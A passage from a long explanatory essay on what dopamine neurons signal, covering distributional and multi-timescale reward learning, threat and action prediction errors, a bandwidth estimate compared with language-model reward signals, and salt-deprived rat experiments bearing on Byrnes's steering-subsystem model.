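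Three of these five accounts can therefore produce differences like those in the mice, and the case against them rests largely on the link between τ and the reversal point. That link could be an artefact of fitting straight lines to dopamine responses that level off for large rewards. The team tested this by refitting the data with a curve that levels off more than the neurons do, and the correlation persisted (0.41, P = 0.006). A theoretical paper from 2026, *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning*, makes the same point in general terms, arguing that a group of neurons representing only the average should not show systematic differences in how they weigh good and bad surprises. The paper relies on the existing recordings.

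A harder problem for the model is that dopamine neurons branch so widely that each striatal neuron lies within reach of many of them. In the model's simplest version, each dopamine neuron trains one prediction, which feeds back to the same neuron. If the signals from many dopamine neurons blended together completely, the separate predictions would merge into one. In Dabney and colleagues' simulations, the method kept working as long as each prediction connected most strongly to roughly the same group of dopamine neurons that trained it. It turned into textbook learning of a single prediction only as the mixing became complete. Nobody has yet mapped these connections well enough to know which case the brain resembles. Matias and five co-authors argue in a 2025 conference abstract, *Broadly-projecting mesolimbic dopamine neurons implement a distributional critic across the striatum*, that even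 widely branching neurons support distributional learning.

There is better evidence that some loop of this kind exists. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* reports that when a class of striatal neurons was stimulated in mice, dopamine neurons responded much as the textbook formula requires, to the discounted new value minus the old one. Dopamine release in turn strengthened the striatal neurons' responses to whatever the animal had just sensed. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reported the result as support for the standard model, which other scientists were questioning. The distributional account extends that model and needs it to be broadly right, but it also requires many loops that keep their predictions separate, which evidence for one loop that subtracts predictions does not establish.

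### Evidence from the neurons that learn

If dopamine neurons send a range of errors, the regions that learn from them should hold a range of predictions. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (Muller, Butler and colleagues, 2024) found such a range in the anterior cingulate cortex of monkeys, an area towards the front of the brain that helps evaluate choices. Some neurons there were optimistic about reward and others pessimistic, and their optimism matched how unequally they responded to good and bad surprises. The level of optimism also changed gradually from one end of the area to the other.

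In the monkey study, Muller and colleagues made the first direct test of whether optimistic neurons change their predictions faster after better-than-expected rewards than after worse-than-expected ones. The mice had already learned their tasks when they were recorded, so the unequal slopes in their neurons were only indirect evidence of unequal learning rates. The monkey recordings came from the cortex, which belongs to the learning subsystem, so they concern what that subsystem stores and don't reveal what the dopamine neurons sent to it.

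In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025) studied the striatum, dopamine's main target. Their experiment closely resembles the comparison between a certain 5 and a gamble on 0 or 10. Thirsty mice learned that two odours meant no water, two meant exactly 4 microlitres, and two meant either 2 or 6 microlitres with equal chance. The safe odours and the gamble odours both average 4 microlitres, so a brain that learned only averages would predict the same amount for both. In a distributional learner, a channel predicts 4 for the safe odours but 2 + 4τ for the gambles, or 2.8 when τ is 0.2 and 5.2 when τ is 0.8.

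The mice licked equally for both kinds of odour, so differences in eagerness could not explain differences in neural activity. The team recorded 13,997 striatal neurons in 12 mice during the second before the water arrived. The patterns of activity for the two gamble odours were more like each other than like the patterns for the safe odours. A program trained to tell one gamble odour from one safe odour also did better than chance at telling the other pair apart, so the neurons represented something other than smell that the gambles had in common.

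This difference was much weaker than the one between water and no water. The main pattern in the activity, which followed the average reward, accounted for about 73% of the variation between odours, while the pattern that separated gambles from safe rewards accounted for about 10%. To their surprise, Lowet and colleagues found fewer individual neurons that tracked the spread than they would have expected from the neurons' odour preferences alone. They could detect information about the spread only when they considered many neurons together.

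They then tested whether dopamine was responsible. Before training five mice, they used a toxin to destroy many of the dopamine neurons that supply one side of the striatum. The damaged side separated water from no water as well as the healthy side did, but it separated gambles from safe rewards less well. A program that used striatal neurons' activity to identify which odour the mouse had smelled also did worse on the damaged side, mainly because it confused the safe odours with the gambles. This resembles the simulation with dogs and birds, in which the spread of rewards taught the learner to tell similar cues apart.

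The mice's remaining knowledge of average rewards has more than one possible explanation. The toxin may have spared enough dopamine neurons for this simpler task, or the healthy side of the brain may have passed the information across. Lowet and colleagues also raise the more radical possibility that animals can learn average rewards without dopamine. If so, the textbook dopamine error signal would be less important for learning average rewards, the role it is best known for.

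The team proposed a mechanism that relies less on each dopamine neuron having its own separate connection to striatal neurons. Most striatal neurons belong to one of two classes, D1 and D2, named after their dopamine receptors. D1 neurons learn mostly from rises in dopamine and D2 neurons mostly from dips, so D1 neurons should come to represent the upper end of the reward distribution and D2 neurons the lower end. A gamble's best outcome, 6 microlitres of water, is further from zero than the safe reward of 4, but its worst outcome, 2 microlitres, is closer. D1 activity should therefore differ more between the gamble and no-water odours than between the safe and no-water odours, and D2 activity should show the reverse. Lowet and colleagues imaged 945 D1 neurons and 1,106 D2 neurons in separate mice and found this pattern.

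In 25 more mice, they used light to excite or silence one class of neuron just before the reward. Their model fitted the resulting changes in licking well, but a similar model that uses quantiles instead of expectiles fitted them about equally well. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that the represented spread affects what an animal does.

Other accounts of the two classes don't require a map of possible rewards. *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency for learning* (Jaskir and Frank, 2023) presents a model in which one pathway emphasises each action's history of good outcomes and the other its history of bad ones. In this model, dopamine amplifies whichever pathway better suits the current environment, which helps the animal choose well whether rewards are plentiful or scarce. Lowet and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers doubt whether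 the brain has any probabilistic code for value. Their experiment with equal averages makes the simplest version of the textbook account hard to defend, but it doesn't settle what the extra information is for.

### How soon the reward will come

Neurons can also differ in the discount factor γ from the textbook formula. The lower γ is, the more a delay reduces a reward's value. With a γ of 0.5 per second, a reward of 1 after one second and a reward of 8 after four seconds are both worth 0.5 now, so a learner with only that channel cannot tell them apart. With a γ of 0.9, the same two rewards are worth 0.9 and about 5.2. A learner with both channels can separate size from delay, much as one with channels that differ in τ can tell a gamble from a safe reward.

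Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, trained eight mice to associate four odours with water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. They analysed 50 of 78 dopamine neurons, excluding those that responded too weakly or erratically. Some neurons responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while others responded gradually less as the delay grew. The estimated discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

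The team applied a fixed mathematical transformation to the whole group's responses and could work out roughly when the water would come, without training a program on the right answers. For the three longer delays, the estimates were more accurate than under a model in which every neuron had the same discount factor, but for the shortest delay they were not.

In a second task, 13 mice watched a virtual corridor move past until they received water at the end. The activity of 90 dopamine neurons rose on average as the reward approached, but it fell significantly in 32 of them. Different discount factors could also explain this. As the mouse gets closer to the water, the value of its position increases, which raises the prediction error, while discounting lowers it. Discounting has a stronger effect in neurons that discount steeply.

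Masset and colleagues recorded 43 neurons in both tasks on the same day. A neuron with a high discount factor in one task tended to have a high one in the other (correlation 0.45, P = 0.0013). This moderate correlation suggests that the discount factor depends partly on the neuron and not only on the task. Dabney and colleagues had predicted that a neuron's relative optimism would also persist across tasks, but they could not test this because they recorded each neuron in only one task.

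A model in which all the neurons shared one prediction and differed only in how they discounted it fitted the corridor results about as well as one with separate predictions, so the results don't establish that the predictions are separate. A neuron's discount factor also did not correlate with how the mouse timed its licking, so the neurons could carry information about timing that didn't guide the animal's behaviour.

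Studies in other species and with other methods also found dopamine signals with different time horizons. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* (2020) reports that presumed dopamine neurons deep in the monkey midbrain reflected rewards further in the future than did neurons nearer the surface and to the side. One neuron from the first group had an estimated discount factor of 0.66, while one from the second had a factor of zero, so it registered only the immediate reward. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (Mohebi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that the time horizon of dopamine release varied across the striatum. This could help with the wiring problem, because channels that go to different places are less likely to mix.

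Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, modeled a learner that represents the joint distribution of reward size and delay. If small rewards tend to come soon and large ones late, a learner that recorded size and delay separately would miss the connection. Sousa told the Champalimaud Foundation (2025), the Lisbon institute where the work took place, that the team suspected the error signals carried more detail than the DeepMind and Harvard researchers had found. The team recorded 43 dopamine neurons, identified with light, in six mice, and again found that the neurons varied both in sensitivity to reward size and in discounting.

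### Many errors from one reward

If the distributional account is right, these results rule out the strictest form of the second premise. Dopamine neurons do not all send the same number, and an engineer copying them would need channels with different learning rates and discount factors. But the innate reward function need not supply much more information, because in the distributional formula every channel receives the same reward. In the example, the errors of +3, 0 and −3 all come from a single reward of 5 and differ only because the channels had learned to expect 2, 5 and 8. The steering subsystem could still be assigning one number to each event, while the learner gains more information by comparing that number with many expectations.

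A distribution over reward also describes only how much reward is coming, with what chance and how soon, not what kind of reward it is. The experiments by Dabney, Lowet, Masset and their colleagues all used water as the reward, so they could not have found a channel for food or company even if one existed. If a mouse valued a food pellet as much as a drop of water, and both came with the same odds and delay, every channel in the model would produce the same errors for both. Some dopamine neurons respond to movement or threat, and *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors* (2025) reviews evidence that dopamine helps animals learn associations "beyond value", but that ability does not come from the range of predictions described here.

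## Dopamine neurons that signal movement, threat and actions: how much information is sent

In the distributional account, all dopamine neurons respond to reward and differ mainly in their reward predictions. But some dopamine neurons also respond to running speed, a puff of air or the animal's choices, and some barely respond to reward. If each kind sends a different signal, the steering subsystem may send more than the few numbers that the hopeful argument's second premise allows.

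### Speed, position and reward in a virtual maze

Many earlier experiments gave animals little to do except wait for a cue and a reward, so dopamine neurons had little else to respond to. *Specialized coding of sensory, motor and cognitive variables in VTA dopamine neurons* (Engelhard, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2019) used a richer task. Twenty mice ran on a ball through a virtual corridor while white towers appeared briefly on the left and right. At the end, a mouse got water if it turned towards the side with more towers, which the mice did 78% of the time. The team used a microscope and a thin lens implanted in the brain to record a protein that glows when a neuron is active. They recorded 303 dopamine neurons, nearly all of them in the ventral tegmental area (VTA).

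| What changed | Share of neurons that responded |
|---|---|
| Whether the mouse received water | 77% |
| Speed, acceleration or direction of view | 45% |
| Whether the previous trial had brought water | 31% |
| Position in the corridor | 30% |
| Appearance of a tower | 25% |
| Whether the mouse was about to choose correctly | 23% |

A program sorted the neurons into five groups. While a mouse ran down the corridor, each group responded most strongly to a different one of the last five variables in the table. Neurons in the same group also tended to lie in the same part of the ventral tegmental area. Dopamine neurons in different places tend to connect to different targets, so a given part of the striatum may receive information about reward and only one or two other variables.

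Once the outcome was known, the groups looked much more alike. All five contained neurons that responded to reward, and in four of them the response was larger when the mouse had less reason to expect water, as the textbook account predicts. The neurons also fluctuated together. The task variables explained about 26% of the variation in a typical neuron's activity, and adding the activity of the other neurons recorded at the same time raised this to 51%.

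### Genetic types with different responses

Some of the differences depend on a neuron's genetic type. In *Unique functional responses differentially map onto genetic subtypes of dopamine neurons*, Azcorra, Gaertner and colleagues (2023) studied three types in the mouse substantia nigra, each identified by a marker gene. They bred mice in which only one of the types glowed, then recorded from that type's branches in the striatum while the mice ran on a treadmill. The mice occasionally got an unexpected drop of water or a puff of air in the face. The table gives responses in units of fluorescence, so only their relative sizes matter.

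| Marker gene | Most active when the mouse | Response to water | Response to air puff |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Calb1* | slows down | 12.4 | 5.3 |
| *Vglut2* | slows down | 7.9 | 15.8 |
| *Anxa1* | speeds up | −0.5 | −3.7 |

The *Anxa1* neurons' response to water was too small to distinguish from zero. Only the *Calb1* neurons responded detectably more to a larger drop of water than to a smaller one, as a reward prediction error should. A program that grouped the recordings by their responses, without using the genetic types, matched 39 of 43 to the right type, compared with about a third expected by chance.

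Each recording averages the signal from the branches inside a ball about 0.3 millimetres across, so it could hide differences between individual neurons, and a few of the *Anxa1* recordings did show a small rise after reward. The results still make it hard to argue that every dopamine neuron carries a strong reward signal. They also give some functional meaning to the many cell types listed in brain atlases, because here neurons that express different genes also send different signals.

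### A separate signal for threats

The tail (rear end) of the striatum receives dopamine mostly from neurons on the outer side of the substantia nigra. In *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli*, Menegas, Akiti and colleagues (2018) found that dopamine activity in the tail depended on how new or intense a stimulus was, not on the value of a reward. *Multiple Dopamine Systems*, a review by two of the same researchers (Watabe-Uchida and Uchida, 2019), reports that air puffs, loud sounds and unfamiliar smells all activated the dopamine branches in the tail, but a bitter taste or a missing reward did not. Water had seemed to activate them too in an earlier experiment, but this response shrank when the researchers masked the noise of the water delivery.

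To test what this dopamine does, the team let mice choose between two water ports and used light to stimulate dopamine branches whenever a mouse drank from one of them. Mice chose that port more often when the stimulation was in the ventral striatum, the lower front part of the striatum, and less often when it was in the tail of the striatum.

In another experiment, the researchers used a toxin to destroy the dopamine neurons that supply the tail of the striatum. Healthy mice avoid a port that delivers air puffs, a bitter taste or less water than the other port. Mice without these neurons stopped avoiding the air puffs, but they still learned to avoid the bitter taste and the smaller reward. If mice learned about everything good and bad from a single number, the damage should have affected all three kinds of avoidance. Watabe-Uchida and Uchida therefore argue that dopamine supports learning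 along at least two axes, one for reward and one for threat.

### Action prediction errors

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found something else in the tail of the striatum. Their mice heard a burst of tones and then went to a port on the left or right, depending on whether the tones were mostly high or mostly low. Dopamine in the tail rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site, and it hardly changed when the mouse got its reward. The researchers interpret this as an action prediction error:

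*action prediction error = action taken − how strongly the animal predicted that action*

Suppose the error is 1 minus the predicted probability of the action the mouse takes. If the mouse's past behaviour gave a 30% chance that it would go left after a low tone, going left produces an error of 0.7. If practice has raised the prediction to 95%, the error is only 0.05. Each error raises the prediction a little, so the mouse becomes more likely to repeat the action whether or not it brought a reward.

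The recordings fit this interpretation. The dopamine response to the movement shrank over training, even after the team allowed for changes in speed and turning. It was smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard that sound. When white noise replaced a familiar sound, the response to the familiar movement grew again, because the noise gave the mouse no basis for predicting it. The response did not change when the reward was larger or smaller than expected, whereas dopamine in the ventral striatum behaved like a reward prediction error.

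The team also used light to release dopamine in the tail of the striatum as mice made a choice. Over the session, the mice came to favour the side opposite the stimulated half of the brain. The same stimulation at the time of the outcome had no effect on later choices, and mice neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received it.

In simulations, a program that learned only from action prediction errors never mastered the task, because it began by choosing at random and learned to keep doing so. A program using only reward prediction errors could learn the task, but adding action prediction errors sped up learning by strengthening choices that reward had already made common. This matches the results in mice, which learned more slowly and less well after the team destroyed the dopamine supply to the tail of the striatum.

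An action prediction error depends on what the animal did and what it usually does, not on whether the action was good. It therefore adds to the information dopamine neurons send without adding anything to the innate reward function, and it could strengthen a bad habit as easily as a good one.

The two accounts of the tail partly conflict. Watabe-Uchida and Uchida describe experiments in which stimulation there drove mice away. Greenstreet and colleagues could not produce any aversion, even with stronger light than they needed to change the mice's choices. They did see responses to threats in the same region of the same mice, so they suggest that two populations of neurons send branches there. The *Vglut2* neurons might carry the threat signal and the *Anxa1* neurons the action signal. Azcorra and colleagues' recordings make this plausible, but nobody has shown that the *Anxa1* neurons send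 action prediction errors.

Dopamine may also respond to surprises that have no value to the animal. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) recorded dopamine release in rats learning to predict neutral cues. The release followed errors in those predictions and, later, errors in predicting reward. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* (Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that dopamine neurons in rats fired more both when a reward came with extra drops and when its flavour changed. If a neuron fires more in both cases, the cells that receive its signal cannot distinguish the two changes from that neuron alone.

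### Evidence for one shared message

The best case for a single signal is the original analysis of the Harvard recordings that Dabney and colleagues later reused. In *Dopamine neurons share common response function for reward prediction error*, Eshel, Tian and colleagues (2016) fitted the neurons' responses to water with one shared curve, scaled up or down for each neuron. Each neuron's scaling factor also predicted how much its response would fall when the mouse expected a reward. For example, three neurons responded to an unexpected drop of 2.5 microlitres with 3.3, 5.5 and 7.5 extra spikes a second. When an odour had signalled that water was coming, the responses fell to 1.5, 2 and 3, so each neuron lost a little more than half of its response. In a separate task, an odour that signalled a 90% chance of water reduced the average response by about 80%.

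On trials when one neuron fired more than usual after a particular event, nearby neurons tended to do so too. A receiving cell therefore gains little by averaging many of these neurons, because their shared noise does not cancel out. But input from only one or a few of them may be enough to carry the whole signal. Eshel and colleagues see this as an advantage, because each dopamine neuron reaches only some targets and each target receives branches from only some dopamine neurons.

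All of these neurons came from a small patch at the side of the ventral tegmental area, and the mice had little to do except smell odours and drink. Eshel and colleagues acknowledged that other regions or harder tasks might reveal more variety. Simple tasks can't fully explain the limited variety, though, because Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, found varied responses while animals learned simple associations. Individual neurons combined information about reward and behaviour.

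One way to reconcile these findings is to separate the signals by speed and size. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (Schultz, 2019) distinguishes the reward prediction error from smaller, slower and more varied changes that accompany movement, motivation and choice. This fits the maze experiment reasonably well, since most neurons there shared a response to reward. It fits the *Anxa1* neurons less well, because they seem to carry the other signals without the response to reward.

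### Separate errors for separate features

Researchers including some of the team behind the maze experiment proposed a more exact reconciliation, the feature-specific model. In the textbook account, the brain estimates the value of a situation and every dopamine neuron receives the same estimate. In the new model, the brain represents a situation by many features, such as position, speed or the presence of a tower. Each feature contributes to the estimated value, and different dopamine neurons receive the contributions of different features.

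The total value is

*V = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + …*

where each weight *w* is what the animal has learned about how much that feature predicts reward. With N channels, the error in channel *i* is

*errorᵢ = reward / N + γ × wᵢ × next value of feature i − wᵢ × present value of feature i*

The channels add up exactly to the textbook formula, because their shares of the reward add up to the whole and the weighted features add up to the total value.

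Suppose a mouse has learned that a light adds 0.4 to the chance of getting a drop of water worth 1, and that a tone adds 0.3. Each cue is a feature that equals 1 when present and 0 when absent. The cues arrive at unpredictable times, and γ is 1, so delay does not reduce the water's value.

| Event | Error in the light channel | Error in the tone channel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The light comes on alone | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
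| The tone comes on alone | 0 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Both come on | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Water follows both | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| No water follows both | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.7 |

When the water comes, each channel receives half of the reward and subtracts the amount its own cue predicted. The light channel's error is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and the tone channel's is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The sum is 0.3, which is what the textbook formula gives for a reward of 1 when the animal expected 0.7.

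A researcher recording these two channels would probably describe one neuron that responds to lights and another that responds to tones, both of which also respond to reward. Engelhard and colleagues found much the same pattern in the maze. As in the distributional account, the innate reward function needs to supply only one number, the 1 for the water.

In the model, a tower on the left raises the expected reward if the left is already ahead, because it makes a correct choice more likely, and lowers it if the left is behind. The model therefore predicts that neurons will respond more strongly to a tower on the side that is ahead, which a purely sensory response would not do. In the mouse recordings, neurons that responded to towers on one side did respond much more strongly when that side was ahead. The towers looked the same in both cases, so the difference must reflect what they implied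 about reward.

If the separate errors blend together in the striatum, the brain learns exactly as it would from one number, and the variety among the neurons is a by-product of the wiring. If the errors stay partly separate, they could help the brain work out which feature to credit. The *Anxa1* neurons are hard to explain with the basic version, because it gives every channel a share of the reward, although its developers have proposed an extension to cover responses to actions in the substantia nigra.

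The source of the features is also uncertain. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* describes dopamine neurons that responded to visual features. Their responses would fit the model if the information came from the visual cortex by way of the striatum, but it could have come from the superior colliculus. This matters for the hopeful argument because the learner partly produces its own training signal if the source is the cortex, whereas the steering subsystem supplies extra information from its own senses if the source is the colliculus.

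### Dopamine as a marker of causes

All these accounts assume that dopamine carries some kind of prediction error. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposed instead that dopamine helps an animal find the causes of rewards. In this model, called ANCCR, the animal learns by looking back at what came before an important event. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a 2026 paper on learning in autism, explains that the memory of earlier events fades at a rate that depends on the usual time between rewards. An animal that is rarely rewarded can therefore look further back.

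How often a cue comes before a reward can be very different from how often a reward follows the cue. Suppose a light comes on 45 times and an animal gets ten drops of water, nine of them just after the light. Looking forward, only 9 of the 45 lights (20%) were followed by water, but looking backward, the light came before 90% of the drops. If lights are otherwise rare, this is good evidence that the light is related to the water, even though water usually doesn't follow it.

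*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025) tested the model by giving extra rewards between trials to mice that had learned to connect a cue with a reward. When the extra rewards came without a cue, the mice licked less after the original cue and their dopamine response to it shrank. When a different cue came before the extra rewards, neither changed. The researchers found that ANCCR could not explain this difference, but the textbook model could if it represented the time between trials in a suitable way. Rewards without a cue can lead the mouse to expect more reward while it waits, so the original cue raises that expectation by less.

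In January 2026, supporters of the causal model replied in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* that animals may treat two cues for the same reward as partly interchangeable. If so, some version of the cue still comes before every reward when the extra rewards are announced, which could protect what the mice had learned. The reply shows that the experiment does not rule out the model, but this defense relies on an extra assumption about how the mice grouped the cues.

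*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, published the following month, provides further evidence against the textbook account. It reports that mice learned more from each reward when the rewards were further apart. The increase was proportional to the interval, so a mouse that got a tenth as many rewards in an hour learned about ten times as much from each, and about the same amount overall. Ordinary models based on prediction errors imply that more practice in the same time should produce more learning. The researchers could explain the result with a model in which dopamine supports backward learning.

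The dispute is still unresolved, and it is more about what dopamine means than how much of it there is. A message that marks an event as worth explaining could be just as short as one that gives the size of an error. But if the finding about intervals is right, the number of rewards poorly predicts how much an animal learns from them.

### An estimate of the bandwidth

With some assumptions, it is possible to estimate how much information dopamine neurons could send over a childhood. The simplest estimate needs four:

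1. All the dopamine neurons send the same number, so there is only one channel.
2. Receiving cells can distinguish eight levels of dopamine, and all eight are equally likely. Each message then carries 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one of eight levels.
3. A new message arrives every second and does not depend on the one before.
4. A person is awake for 16 hours a day, or 57,600 seconds.

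Together these give

*3 bits × 57,600 = 172,800 bits a day*

or about 1.3 billion bits in 20 years. This is roughly 160 megabytes, about a fifth of what the human genome can hold. With the earlier figure of 100 trillion synapses in the cortex, it comes to one bit for every 80,000 synapses.

None of the four assumptions is a measurement. The number of independent channels matters most, and the number of levels matters least, since doubling it to 16 adds only one bit to each message. Treating all the levels as equally likely overstates the information more than the choice of how many levels to use. An animal that predicts its rewards well has few large errors, so the signal should usually be near its resting level.

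| Assumption | Bits per second | Bits in 20 years | Cortical synapses per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel, all eight levels equally likely | 3 | 1.3 billion | 80,000 |
| One channel, at its resting level 90% of the time | 0.75 | 0.3 billion | 320,000 |
| A thousand channels that always match | 3 | 1.3 billion | 80,000 |
| Two channels that match three quarters of the time | 4.5 | 1.9 billion | 53,000 |
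| Five independent channels | 15 | 6.3 billion | 16,000 |

Five independent channels, each with eight levels, can form 8⁵ = 32,768 combinations, so they can carry 15 bits. A thousand channels that always match can form only eight combinations, the same as one channel. Copies can make a message more reliable or help it reach more cells, but they do not increase the number of possible messages.

If all of the roughly 400,000 dopamine neurons in the human midbrain sent independent messages, the total over 20 years would be about 500 trillion bits, or five for every synapse in the cortex, and the signal would no longer be narrow. The recordings rule this out, because Eshel and colleagues found neurons with nearly the same response curve, and Engelhard and colleagues found that even neurons with different specialities shared much of their activity. The number of independent channels is therefore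 probably far below the number of neurons, but these experiments don't establish what it is. The five groups in the maze don't give that number either, since they depended on which variables the researchers measured.

Even on a fairly generous estimate, dopamine neurons send far less information than the senses. Each human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so if each fibre carried one bit a second, the two eyes would send 2 million bits a second, almost 700,000 times as much as the single dopamine channel. Neighbouring fibres often carry similar information, but even if 99% of it were repetition, the eyes would still send nearly 7,000 times as much. Most of the detail in the cortex must therefore come from the senses and from the cortex's own activity. Dopamine can influence which parts of that detail the brain strengthens or uses.

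Developers of language models often train them with rewards that carry even less information. In one common method, the model writes a whole answer and then receives a single reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward carries at most one bit, whether the answer is ten words long or ten thousand. A million such answers supply at most a million bits, which the single dopamine channel in the estimate would send in about six days. But this comparison overstates the brain's advantage, because most waking seconds contain no food, pain or praise, and the dopamine signal in those seconds depends mostly on the animal's own predictions. Some developers similarly train a second network to estimate the value of an unfinished answer, which turns one final reward into a prediction error at every step.

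The second premise is therefore right about the scale of the signal but wrong if it means one number is enough. Reward and threat appear to need separate channels, since mice can lose one kind of learning and keep the other. The estimate also covers only dopamine, while the steering subsystem sends hormones, other brain chemicals and the separate signals, such as those for crying or goosebumps, that Byrnes believes train his Thought Assessors.

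A signal that carries little information can still have a large effect if the learner already has good options to choose from. Picking one of a thousand familiar actions takes only about ten bits, but describing one of them to a brain that had never learned it would take far more.

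## Salt-deprived rats: changing what an animal wants without retraining

Learning from reward prediction errors takes repeated experience, but an animal's needs can change overnight. An experiment at the University of Michigan suggests that rats suddenly short of salt don't have to find out by trial and error that salt has become worth having. If so, the steering subsystem can do more than train the cortex.

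### A lever that signalled salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, fitted 12 rats with tubes that squirted liquid into their mouths. From time to time, a metal lever came out of the cage wall with a sound, and the rat then got a squirt of salt water about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever with a different sound was followed by sugar water, and a third was followed by neither. The rats got the liquids whether or not they pressed a lever. After at least 50 pairings, they approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

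The researchers then injected two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe sodium deficiency. According to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), laboratory animals almost never run short of sodium because their food contains plenty, so the state was probably new to these rats. The next day the levers came out again, but no liquid followed. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats were sniffing and nibbling it within seconds (P = 0.008). They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not rise, and they still ignored the third lever. Over 80% of the rats also stuck out their tongues or licked their paws while the salt lever was out, as rats do when something tastes good.

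The researchers let the rats taste the salt water again only after that. The rats now seemed to like it, but tasting it did not make the lever more attractive. Five days later, when the rats had recovered their sodium, the lever no longer attracted them and some of their old avoidance had returned, although they had not tasted the strong salt solution in the meantime.

To see which brain regions were involved, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after they have been active, in 21 other rats. One group saw the salt lever while sodium-deficient, a second tasted salt while deficient, a third was only deficient, and a fourth was in its normal state. The table compares the first group with the fourth.

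| Region | Increase in Fos | P |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus accumbens (part of the ventral striatum), front of the medial shell | 1,700% | 0.004 |
| Ventral pallidum, front half | over 600% | 0.006 |
| Infralimbic cortex | over 550% | 0.021 |
| Ventral tegmental area | over 450% | 0.033 |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | over 333% | 0.11 |

The groups were small, and the rise in the orbitofrontal cortex could easily be due to chance. Dayan and Berridge (2014) point out in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that salt deficiency alone produced no significant rise in the ventral tegmental area. They also describe earlier recordings from the ventral pallidum, where neurons fired more only when a cue for salt coincided with a need for it. The cue was a sound with no clear location, so the rats could not approach it, and movement does not explain the firing. These measurements identify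 regions that respond to the combination, but they don't reveal which region turned the prospect of salt from bad to good.

### Why reward training alone can't explain it

In the textbook account, a cue's value changes only when a prediction error corrects it. Suppose the disgusting salt is worth −1 and each pairing corrects the lever's value by a tenth of the error. After 50 pairings, the lever's value is about −0.99. The injection doesn't change this number, because the rat has neither seen the lever nor tasted the salt since. The rat should therefore avoid the lever when it reappears. Each appearance without salt brings the value closer to zero, but never above it. Even if salt followed and was now worth +1, the value would take seven pairings to become positive.

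Including the state of the body among the things the rat learns about doesn't help much. A learner that had never been short of sodium could keep its old estimate or become less certain, but it would have no reason to expect salt to be good now.

Dayan and Berridge conclude that the rats must have learned that the lever predicted a very salty taste separately from how good or bad that taste had been. Their brains could then combine the expected taste with the body's current state. The psychologist Frederick Toates suggested in the 1980s that cues and bodily states interact in this way, according to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*.

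Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula that, in its simplest form, adds log κ to the cue's learned value, where κ (kappa) stands for the brain's current state. When κ is 1, its logarithm is zero and the learned value doesn't change. If the learned value is −1 and κ rises to 7.4, the natural logarithm adds 2 and the cue is immediately worth +1. A single κ for the whole brain would also have added 2 to the other levers, but neither became more attractive. The adjustment has to apply only to cues for salt, so the brain still needs to know what each cue predicts.

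### Where the revaluing might happen

Byrnes's explanation relies on Thought Assessors, circuits that learn to predict particular reactions of the steering subsystem. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), he proposes that the lever triggers the same prediction of imminent salt whether or not the rat needs any. An innate rule in the hypothalamus or brainstem then treats that prediction as good if the body has too little sodium and bad if it has enough. The rat therefore doesn't have to relearn anything, and the steering subsystem doesn't need a concept of a lever.

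This replaces his account in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), which he now labels deprecated. In that account he already favoured a separate circuit that learns to predict the taste of salt, but he described the rats as carrying out a plan to get salt. He later acknowledged that nibbling the lever had never achieved anything. He also suggested at first that merely thinking about salt was rewarding, but changed this to a reward for expecting salt more strongly than before after readers objected.

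Alternatively, the cortex might imagine an outcome and look up how good it would be in the body's present state. The game-playing program AlphaZero does something similar by applying the real rules of winning and losing to imagined positions. A rat's cortex would need access to the real innate reward function, and Byrnes argued in 2020 that this was unrealistic. The function depends on thousands of pain receptors, on hormones and on several brain regions, and he couldn't see how the brain would run all of that on an imaginary event.

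Byrnes's own proposal partly resembles the one he rejects, since sending a prediction to the hypothalamus and getting an evaluation back is also a kind of query. With free access to the reward function, the cortex could evaluate anything it could imagine, however remote, but in his model the steering subsystem receives only a limited set of predictions, mostly about the immediate future.

### When rats have to taste first

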